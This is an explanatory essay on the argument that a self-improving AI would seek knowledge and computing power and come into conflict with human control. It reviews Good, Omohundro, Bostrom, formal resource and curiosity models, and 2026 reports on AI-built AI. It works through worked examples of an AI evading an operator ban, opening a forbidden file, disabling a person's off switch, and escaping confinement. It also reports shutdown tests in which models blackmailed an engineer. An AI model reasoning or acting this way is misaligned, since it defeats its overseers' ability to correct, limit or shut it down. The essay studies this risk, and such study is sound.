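# Whether a self-improving AI would seek more knowledge and computing power and so come into conflict with human control

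## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

According to a long-standing argument, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can improve itself would come into conflict with the people who control it. Knowledge and computing power are useful for almost anything, so a capable enough system would try to get more of both, whatever its purpose. Anyone who tried to limit it, correct it or switch it off would then be in its way. The argument doesn't depend on the system being malicious, or caring about people one way or the other.

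The argument has four steps. ("Agent" means any system that chooses its actions for the sake of what they bring about.)

1. More knowledge and more computing power help an agent achieve nearly any goal.
2. A capable agent will therefore pursue them.
3. The limits that people place on the agent stand in the way.
4. The agent will therefore resist those limits.

Each step in this argument can fail on its own, so it is not a proof, despite its two "therefores". Extra computing power may not help with a given goal, or may take more resources to acquire than it is worth. An agent might recognise that growth would help but decide that modifying itself is too risky. People might give it all the computing power it could use, so that it never meets a limit. Or it might accept a limit, either because resistance would probably fail or because its designers succeeded in building it to do so.

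The claim is also narrower than the case for catastrophe that often accompanies it, since an AI could seek resources, resist the people who refused to provide them, and lose. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divide the wider case into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could end in disaster, and why anyone would build such systems.

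### From Good to Bostrom

In 1951, Alan Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he expected that we would still feel humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

The self-improvement part of the claim comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a hypothetical machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If people need the machine's help to control it, their control depends on what the machine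 is disposed to do.

Good did not explain why a machine would improve itself without being asked. In an earlier version of the idea, from 1959, people have the machine design its successor. By 1970 he had become more worried about motives. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reprints a passage in which Good doubts that cutting the power would be simple. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men with no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians.

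Decades later, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and then the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a general reason why an AI might grow without being asked to. Omohundro described a set of "basic drives" in advanced AI in 2008. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else it values. One of the two theses he defends, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about the decimals of pi.

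Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals, which agents pursue as means to their final goals, are convergent. By this he means that reaching them would make an agent more likely to get what it ultimately wants, across a wide range of goals and situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, a critic, observes that Bostrom advises humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means.

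The definition moves from "this would help" to "agents will probably do it" within a single sentence, and much of the later dispute is about that step. Popular versions also tend to drop its hedges ("wide range", "many"). Bostrom himself allows that an agent with reliable expert advice might have little use for more intelligence of its own. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

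### Goals, utility and training

In this debate, a system has a goal if it chooses actions because they lead to a particular outcome, and would choose different ones if those were more likely to lead to it. Bales and colleagues stress that the argument doesn't depend on the system being conscious or having humanlike desires. Bostrom dislikes even the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have good instrumental reasons to file tax returns, but we don't say they have a drive to file them.

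Theorists usually make goals precise with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since agents rarely know what will happen, they compare actions by expected utility. To calculate it, they multiply each outcome's utility by its probability given the action, then add up the results.

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

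An example with invented numbers shows how the four steps fit together. Suppose an AI's only goal is to prove a certain theorem. A proof has utility 1 and no proof has utility 0. With its present computers, the AI has a 60 percent chance of success, so its expected utility is 0.6. Doubling its computing power would raise the chance to 80 percent and the expected utility to 0.8. More computing power is therefore useful to the AI, even though nobody gave it the goal of acquiring any.

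If its operators forbid the extra machines, the AI could try to evade the ban. With probability p it succeeds and has its 80 percent chance of a proof; otherwise the operators notice and switch it off, and there is no proof. Evasion then has an expected utility of 0.8p, which exceeds the 0.6 from complying only if p is above 0.75. If p is 0.5, evasion has an expected utility of 0.4 and the AI does better to comply, but if p is 0.9, the figure is 0.72 and it does better to evade the ban.

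But if we change the utility function so that any outcome reached by breaking the ban loses 0.3, even certain success at evasion is worth only 0.5, and the AI complies however capable it becomes. Whether it resists depends on both its abilities and its values, so the argument needs premises about both.

But developers of today's large models don't write down a utility function of this kind. They rely largely on reinforcement learning, in which the designer doesn't specify how to do a task. The system repeatedly attempts the task and receives a score, called the reward, which the training procedure uses to modify the system so that it does better. The resulting system may not behave as the designer intended. Bales and colleagues describe a system that earned reward for points in a boat-racing game and learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning, because its designers had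 picked the wrong reward. Another system had a sensible reward, but it learned to gather shields against monsters and kept gathering them in settings outside training that had no monsters. Both are small cases of misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what the people responsible for it want.

It is still an open question whether training produces goals in the full sense. Joe Carlsmith, whose work Bales and colleagues discuss, expects goal pursuit to emerge because it is very useful for complex tasks. Eric Drexler argues that developers can and should build advanced systems without it. If Drexler is right and developers follow his advice, the argument would not apply to their systems, because it assumes an agent that pursues goals.

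### Kinds of self-improvement and kinds of control

Self-improvement means that an AI system raises its own capability, or that of its successor. Capability here means "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that Turchin (2018) adopts in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*. The definition does not specify which goals.

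A system can improve itself in at least four ways. It can learn, by gathering data or running tests, and so do better with the machinery it has. It can obtain more computing power, through faster chips or more of them. It can change its own code or its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. And it can build a successor, a separate system that takes over the work. Learning and changing weights overlap, since training on new data changes the weights, but a model can also take in information while it runs without changing its weights. Turchin counts changes to the goal system as a further level of self-improvement, but a system with new goals may be no more capable.

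An agent that acquires more chips keeps its goals, but one that rewrites itself or builds a successor may produce a system that no longer works towards them. This uncertainty grows if the process repeats, which is what people mean by recursive self-improvement. In *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, an October 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette, the law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain compares it to a family tree in which an AI creates a better AI, which creates its own child, and so on. He adds that each generation might also revise what counts as "better", so later descendants could differ a great deal from the first.

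Human control also takes several forms. People can shut a system down, correct its goals by retraining or editing it, or limit its resources and scope. These limits can cover how many chips it runs on, which networks it can reach and what it may do without asking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives a similar list in its voluntary risk framework, quoted in a National Law Review article as "the ability to shut down, modify, or have human intervention into systems".

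An AI's growth conflicts most directly with human limits on its resources and scope. The same article suggests that firms require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor, which is a limit on self-improvement itself. Shutdown and correction conflict with growth less directly. An agent could have reason to avoid both even if it had all the computing power it could use, because it can't pursue its goals when it is off and would pursue something else if people changed them.

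Limits of this sort already exist. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), on 20 July 2026 the company shut down the service that ran its training environments after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. On 7 August it confined its Astra model to higher-security environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59.2 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Restricting one model therefore hardly limited the research programme, and this did not require any AI to resist the restriction.

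### Being able to resist and being disposed to

A system is able to resist control if it has the skills and access to do so. It is disposed to resist if it would use them given the opportunity. Good's scheming machine of 1970 has both the ability and the disposition. In the Harvard interview, the interviewer separates the two, saying that current models are not thought able to cause a human catastrophe and asking Zittrain why they would cause one if they became able. Zittrain answers that some safety researchers worry less about hostility than about systems with projects of their own that people might get in the way of.

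Good behaviour is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the theorem example, the AI with an even chance of escaping detection complies, and so does the AI whose utility function penalises rule-breaking, so they look identical from outside. If that chance rises to 90 percent, only the AI with the penalty still complies. Bostrom ends his paper with a similar point. His pi-calculating machine may cooperate for as long as cooperation yields more decimals, and would turn on people once it expected more from destroying them.

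Corrigibility, as researchers use the term, means accepting correction and shutdown and not undermining them. Shutdown resistance is a looser term for any behaviour that prevents or delays a shutdown, whatever the motive. It covers both a program that ignores a stop command because of a bug and one that works out that staying on will serve its goal, but the argument is only about the second kind.

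### Where self-improvement stands in late 2026

AI systems now do a large and growing share of the work of building AI, under human direction. In a January 2026 workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues already described these systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. CORE-Bench, a public test cited in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, gives some outside support. It gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and requires it to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

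Most of the other evidence comes from the companies themselves. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic, its developer, in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In September the company added a prototype R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, and over 90 percent of the work was at "collaborates" or higher. No measured area had reached AL5.

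These numbers deserve some caution. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. In May, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. The new index uses internal work records instead, which is probably an improvement, but Anthropic is still evaluating its own work.

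OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly takes this to measure how much work people hand to agents, since it doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI reports that people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

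The "building a successor" kind of self-improvement is under way, but people are in charge of it. The systems do this work because their employers' staff assign it, much as Good pictured in 1959. The figures are therefore evidence about ability, and almost no evidence about whether an AI would pursue its own growth if nobody asked it to. People disagree about ability too. Zittrain reports that some see today's models as pattern-matchers, poorly suited to the conceptual leaps that improvement requires, while others think the models have enough human ideas to work with that they can rapidly prototype and test designs unlike their own. He says that anyone with a firm timetable strikes him as "deluded or selling something".

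## Why would an AI with some other goal want more knowledge and computing power?

### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, identified several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. The paper defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A system needs only a goal and the ability to foresee the effects of its actions to have them.

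Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, gives a short version of the argument, using a chess-playing robot as the example. If the robot is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware. A better algorithm would improve its play in every later game. But a botched change could alter its goals, and it would then do badly by its present standards from then on. The robot would therefore want to understand itself in detail before changing anything.

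Omohundro also expects such systems to make their preferences consistent. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would keep paying to travel from one to the next, and a competitor could profit by selling it the tickets. In the economic theory he relies on, an agent is safe from this kind of exploitation only if it behaves as though it maximises expected utility. A system that examines itself could look for all its weaknesses, including those its competitors haven't found. He concludes that self-improving systems would come to resemble the ideal agents in economics textbooks. The formal results below assume such agents, and it's far from clear that today's models are close to that ideal.

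An AI would want resources for a similar reason. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Its utility function counts only chess, so nothing in it weighs against breaking into computers or robbing banks. The robot would also have reason to gather information by trading, spying or building better sensors.

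The same article describes a rarely mentioned limit on the drive for more computing power. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational system moves resources between its parts until an extra unit would be equally useful in any of them. More computing power is therefore often not the most useful thing it could add. For example, a chess robot with plenty of processors but a poor knowledge of openings should spend its next dollar on learning openings.

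### What is information worth?

Omohundro gives a reason for an agent to want knowledge, but he doesn't show how much it would give up to get it. I. J. Good, who had described the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, published a theorem in 1967 that helps with this question. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone who knows that the champion jockey will ride a horse should also consider everything else they know before betting on it. Torsell (2024) reconstructs Good's proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and identifies Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage as forerunners.

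Good's agent can choose among several actions, and how well each one turns out depends on which of several hypotheses is true. It can choose now, or make a free observation and then choose. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis, P(E) for the probability of an observation, and U(A, H) for the utility of action A if H is true. The two options then have these expected utilities:

Choose now: max over A of Σ P(H) × U(A, H)

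Learn first: Σ P(E) × [max over A of Σ P(H | E) × U(A, H)]

An agent that learns before it acts can choose a different action for each observation, instead of one action for every possibility. It can't expect to do worse by looking, because it could still ignore the observation and act as it would have anyway. It expects to do better unless a single action is at least as good as the others whatever it sees.

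Suppose action A yields 10 or 0 with equal chance, and action B always yields 4. Without more information, an agent picks A and expects 5. If it first learns how A will turn out, it picks A when A yields 10 and B when A yields 0, so it expects (10 + 4)/2 = 7. The information is worth 7 − 5 = 2.

The agent would accept a loss of at most 2 to get the answer, whether from spending money or from conflict with people. Suppose the answer is in a file that its operators have told it not to open. If they catch it, they switch it off and it gets 0. If the probability of being caught is q, opening the file has an expected utility of 7(1 − q), which is better than 5 only if q is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. At a higher risk, the agent does better to leave the file alone and choose A without knowing the answer.

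Weaker evidence is worth less. A test of A that is right 80 percent of the time raises the agent's expected utility to 6, so it is worth 1. A test that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because even after a bad result, A still has a 40 percent chance of yielding 10. That gives A an expected utility of 4, the same as B, so the agent has learned something about A but has no reason to switch. Once the agent knows for certain how A will turn out, no further fact can help it make this choice. Unless it values knowledge for its own sake, it stops wanting more when nothing left to learn would change what it does.

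That limit can still be high. If the same fact bears on a hundred choices like this one, it is worth 200 in total, so giving up 50 once to learn it makes sense, though it would not for a single choice. An AI with a broad, long-running goal would therefore have much more reason to learn general things about the world, and about the people in it, than an AI with one decision to make.

The proof also requires the agent to maximise expected utility and to update its probabilities by the standard rule, replacing P(H) with P(H | E) once it has observed E. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to evidence that the agent is unsure about. Gathering the information must also have no drawbacks for the agent, and it must not affect the events that determine how well the agent's actions turn out. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls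 Good's conclusion "clearly false" as he stated it, and looks for the problem in assumptions like these. Such assumptions will often be false for an AI under human control. Even if information is easy to get, gathering it has a drawback if people respond to the AI's snooping by restricting it.

Good's theorem also doesn't cover computing power. Its agent works out every expected utility without effort, so a faster processor wouldn't help it. A chess program, by contrast, has the complete rules, which determine the best move, but it can't search far enough to find that move. More computation helps a limited system like this in much the same way as information does, by revealing answers that were implicit in what the system already had. Presumably, as with information, extra searching is worth something only if it might change the move.

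### A model of taking resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument into mathematical form, with computing power as one resource among many. The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. More resources make more actions available, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent follows the plan that gives the highest total utility across the regions' final states.

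An agent may be indifferent to a region, meaning that its utility is the same whatever happens there, even if people live in it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for a region that may need some resources at first but eventually returns them with a surplus, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than was used to make them. They prove that if a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to would yield resources that let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

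The result still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the region's resources would gain it more utility elsewhere than Δu, the difference in value to the agent between the best and worst outcomes in the region. Suppose the agent can reach a utility of 100 elsewhere without those resources and 110 with them. It takes them if Δu is 5, but if Δu is 15, the theorem no longer applies and the agent may do better to leave the region alone.

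They also give a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent wants 1s. It can burn a bit, destroying it to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to flip a bit elsewhere. If it doesn't care about a region, it burns all of its bits, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip. If it does care about the region, it turns bits there into 1s and burns most of what is left over. Either way, it changes the region's pattern of bits regardless of what anyone living there prefers.

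In the model, an agent leaves resources alone if taking them uses more resources than it yields, if it has no use for them, or if it values the region enough as it is. Even an agent that could harvest better resources elsewhere, such as sunlight in the asteroid belt, would gain by also taking Earth's, as long as this yielded more than it used. The agent would trade with people only while trade brought in more than force.

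Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The conclusion follows quickly because extra resources can never hurt the agent in their model. The agent has perfect foresight and exists outside the universe it acts on, so its destruction has to be modelled separately. The theorems also guarantee only that the agent takes something from the region, which is much weaker than the paper's claim that such agents "tend to seize all available resources". Computing power fits awkwardly into the model because an agent that always finds the best plan doesn't need help thinking. They suggest letting an agent with more computing power act more often, but call such devices ad hoc.

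The model is still a good answer to people who expect an AI with no interest in humans to ignore them. What it can't tell us is whether the AIs that people actually build would resemble its agent. (Later theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues take a different approach, counting the options an agent keeps open.)

### When would it have enough?

Even a modest goal could lead an AI to seek more resources. Bostrom considered an AI whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. When it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking and acquires more resources for further tests. Each test is worth less than the one before, but the AI continues as long as nothing else it could do has a higher expected utility.

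Whether the AI ever stops testing depends on what it gives up to run each test. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a mistake and each test cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was. The first test lowers the chance by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the AI counts each test as a loss equivalent to 0.05 points, it runs two and stops. If it counts no loss, it never stops. Diminishing returns therefore restrain an AI only if it counts the right losses. An AI that counted its electricity bill but not the harm to other people would still take whatever resources it could get cheaply.

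Crawford (2023), who finds the argument exaggerated, replies that nobody has an economic reason to build a system that ignores costs, since a real paperclip factory exists to make a profit. He thinks that only extreme optimisation pressure would turn an innocuous goal into a grab for resources, and that people will want to build AI systems that take return on investment into account. He seems right about what people will want, but training can produce a system that pursues something its designers never intended, as with the boat that went round in circles collecting points.

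Another idea, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace to Herbert Simon in 1956, is an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. They worry that it might build a second, more ambitious agent to do the job, since that plan would also clear the threshold. Crawford calls this kind of worry "piling speculation on top of speculation". The threshold doesn't rule out such a plan, but the agent would have no particular reason to choose it over a more modest one, so the objection doesn't show much about what is likely.

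An AI with a short deadline has less reason to seek more computing power. Suppose a calculation takes ten hours on the machines an AI has, and five hours on twice as many. Getting the extra machines saves time only if the AI can do it in under five hours. For a one-hour job, it would have to get them within thirty minutes. Omohundro points out that an efficiency improvement uses resources once but benefits a system over its lifetime. A system with years of work ahead of it therefore has a much stronger reason to improve than one that answers a question and stops.

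Some goals also give an AI a direct reason not to grow. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible, and treats both as rare, pathological cases. But a goal can include a milder preference against using resources, and a designer might well want to give an AI such a goal.

### Does a wish to survive come from evolution?

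Other critics think the argument persuades people because they wrongly expect machines to share humans' evolved desire to survive and get ahead. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never needed to evolve and so didn't develop the survival instinct that leads to a wish to dominate others. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), complained that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

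In January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to lie, and that AI agents can now acquire the will to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that his view of evolution is skewed.

But Omohundro and Bostrom don't argue from evolution. On his blog, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro replies that the drives he describes apply to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies. Pinker's view that intelligence doesn't determine what you want is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

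The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same reply in a public debate with LeCun, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes. He described a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions with uncertain results and collects rewards. In his example, the agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that would switch off that person first. Russell pointed out that the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person would switch the agent off. The agent needs no survival instinct to do this. It presses the button because it can't fetch the coffee once it has been switched off.

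This is mathematically correct, and it shows that an AI could have a reason to protect itself without having evolved an instinct to do so. But Russell's agent loses nothing by pressing the button. If the chance that the person switches it off is 1 percent and the coffee is worth 1, pressing the button gains 0.01. If pressing it also carries an expected loss greater than 0.01, for example because the button might fail and the person might retaliate, the agent does better to leave it alone. The reason to resist may therefore be very weak.

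The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, rejects the earlier assumption that an AI must have a persistent goal that makes staying switched on useful. A chess engine chooses moves that lead to checkmate, but it does not resist if you close the program one move before it wins. Its goal covers only the current game, whereas the goal of Omohundro's robot covers all the games it might play in future. Boudry wants designers to give AI systems goals that apply only while the system is running and are always subject to further instructions. He might also add a rule that any resistance sets the reward to zero.

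This is sensible advice, though the last part wouldn't work on Russell's coffee robot as it stands. The robot already gets zero if someone switches it off, so it has nothing to lose by resisting and something to gain if nobody notices. The conditional goal is more important, but training may not reliably produce one. Boudry concedes that AI systems left to compete and reproduce without human supervision could well develop a robust drive to survive, and he thinks a ban on self-replicating AI is probably justified.

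Russell has since offered another argument, which does involve evolution. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he told the newspaper's leadership summit that since about 2020 AI developers have been building systems that imitate people. The people who produced the training data wanted to stay alive, get rich and gain power, and he expects systems trained on it to have "all of those same objectives". If he is right, a machine that never evolved could still acquire evolved drives from people, so LeCun's conclusion would not follow from his premise, which would still be true.

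Russell cites tests in which systems that expected to be shut down found compromising material in the responsible engineer's email and blackmailed him. He said that we know "for a fact" that they have a very strong self-preservation instinct, which is more than such tests can establish. Boudry interprets a similar test of Claude as role-play, because every part of the scenario pointed towards blackmail and the model continued the story as human writing would suggest. Both men trace the behaviour to human text, but they disagree about whether it reflects a lasting disposition or a role that the model plays when the scenario calls for it. Boudry thinks that even role-play is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to your email and bank account.

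An agent that resists shutdown because it calculates that staying on is useful should behave differently from one that resists because it imitates people. The first would resist only when staying on served its task and the gain was worth the risk, so it should stop resisting once the task was finished. The second might resist with nothing at stake, especially in a situation that resembled human stories about danger. An imitated wish for wealth or power might also lack the limits described above, since some people go on wanting money long after they have run out of things to buy. But human writing also describes many people who retire, hand over their work and do as they're told, and Russell's argument doesn't show which kind of person a model would imitate.

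## What if knowledge itself is the AI's goal?

Good's agent stops gathering information once nothing it could learn would change what it does. An AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake would keep gathering it, so it might seem more likely to come into conflict with people. But the entrepreneur Elon Musk thinks a maximally curious AI would be the safest kind to build.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

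The researcher Laurent Orseau began defining knowledge-seeking agents in 2011. Like Good's agent, they start with a probability for each of many hypotheses about how the world works, and update those probabilities as they observe. But learning is all they value. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes two versions. An entropy-seeking agent chooses the actions whose results it expects to find most surprising. An information-seeking agent, which Orseau defined with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter in 2013, chooses the actions that it expects to change its probabilities most. For an observation E, its gain in bits is a sum over the hypotheses:

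Information gain = Σ P(H | E) × log₂ [P(H | E) / P(H)]

Suppose an agent has two buttons and thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two worlds. One button lights a lamp only in the first world. The other tosses two fair coins in either world. An information-seeking agent gains one bit from the lamp button, which reveals which world it is in, and nothing from the coin button. An entropy-seeking agent prefers the coins because four equally likely results are more surprising than two, and it could go on watching them forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same criticism, that in worlds involving chance, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from working out which world it is in.

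An agent that wants a high reward signal might tamper with its own sensors to fake one. An information-seeking agent has no reason to do this, because if it rigs the lamp to light every time, the lamp lights in both worlds and the agent learns nothing from it. An entropy-seeking agent, however, could still be drawn to a random-number generator. People could in principle keep a reward-seeking agent idle by giving it all the reward it can register, but an information-seeking agent would be harder to placate because it would still want access to the real world.

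Both definitions measure only what the agent learns up to a fixed time, so survival has value only as a means of learning more. An agent with something left to learn therefore has a reason to avoid being destroyed or switched off. But if one experiment would yield 3 bits and then destroy the agent, while everything else it could learn would yield 2, the agent would do the safe experiments first and the fatal one last.

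An AI that values only knowledge could run out of things to learn. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so is the information it can gain. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, it can expect to gain at most 10 bits, however long it runs. A realistic set of hypotheses about the universe would be vastly larger, so this limit isn't very reassuring. Until it reached the limit, a real system would need sensors, laboratories and computing power to learn, and anyone who restricted these would be obstructing its only goal.

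### What happens to an agent that tries everything?

Designers usually want an agent to learn so that it can do something else better, and the agent must decide how much to explore. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, which is more likely to go on an "expedition" the more it expects to learn from it. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in any environment a computer could simulate, its expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

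Cohen and colleagues proved that even this guarantee is dangerous. They assume that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever. For any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, either cause it or reach a point after which it is inaccessible, meaning roughly that nothing the agent does could bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can't even destroy itself has lost much of its normal power.

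The proof depends on showing that the agent must try everything repeatedly. Suppose it has tried some course of action ten times and never tries it again. Its experience so far is consistent with a world in which the eleventh attempt brings maximal reward forever. To be optimal in that world too, it has to make the eleventh attempt, and then the twelfth, and so on. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of destroying it, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred attempts and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving five hundred.

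An agent that maximises expected utility can choose not to test an action that might turn out to be better. One of the three researchers made the same choice as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough but never tried, though it bothered him that he could be missing out. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 from some unknown moment onwards, or never. At the start, trying the second action once has an expected value of 0.5875, so the agent tries it. If it fails at step 100, another attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent sticks with the safe action. Such an agent is not guaranteed to become optimal in every environment, which the researchers think is reasonable.

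The theorem covers any event, including ones that harm people who share the environment. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to poison a city's water supply, each with at least some fixed chance of success, it will eventually do so, even without any hostility towards the people who live there. People could try to make the event inaccessible by confining the agent. But escaping is also an event, and if a weakness in the confinement gives the agent a 1 percent chance of escape each time it tries, it will eventually escape.

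The theorem implies that, to be safe to live with, an AI must be willing to leave some things unknown. It is more a warning about a design goal than a forecast, since it doesn't establish how long any of this would take or whether the agent would destroy itself before it harmed anyone else.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and they prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But the exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices, and the probability that Mentee defers falls towards zero, so the design doesn't give people lasting control.

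### Would a curious AI spare people?

In 2023, when his company xAI was new, Musk proposed making AI safe by making it maximally curious. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes him as saying that such an AI would be "pro-humanity", because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this approach to programming in a morality, since someone would then have to decide whose morality to use.

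Scott Alexander likes the spirit of the plan but thinks it won't work, and would turn out badly if it did. He observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might learn what it wanted about human flourishing and move on. Or it might scan people, dispose of the originals and study simulations that need few resources.

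The behaviour of the theoretical agents supports several of Alexander's points. Once an information-seeking agent had learned the rules of human behaviour, it would value what remained unpredictable about people no more than the coin tosses. Alexander also imagines an AI that replaces humans with random noise because noise is more complex. He calls this scenario exaggerated, but the entropy-seeking agent does something very close to it when it chooses the coins.

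Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to train an AI to be curious in the intended sense. An AI rewarded for curious-seeming behaviour might explore lost cities and distant moons while its actual goal was to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that human curiosity is selective. A child who loves dinosaurs may find his history homework boring. To share our sense of what is interesting, an AI would need to learn a good deal about human values, and making it curious was supposed to avoid the problem of specifying those values.

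Musk still held the view in 2026. In a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said xAI's mission was to understand the universe and argued that this requires an AI to care about how humanity develops. Patel objected that people might not be as interesting as whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would free up resources for only a minuscule increase in the number of robots, and would lose all the information associated with humanity.

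This is a better argument than the comparison with Mars because it considers how much the AI would gain from getting rid of us. But it shows at most that a curious AI would keep the information, which might require only records or a small captive population. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why an AI that wanted variety wouldn't make its robots different from each other. He also points out that an AI trying to understand the universe would benefit from making it easier to understand. For example, the question "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

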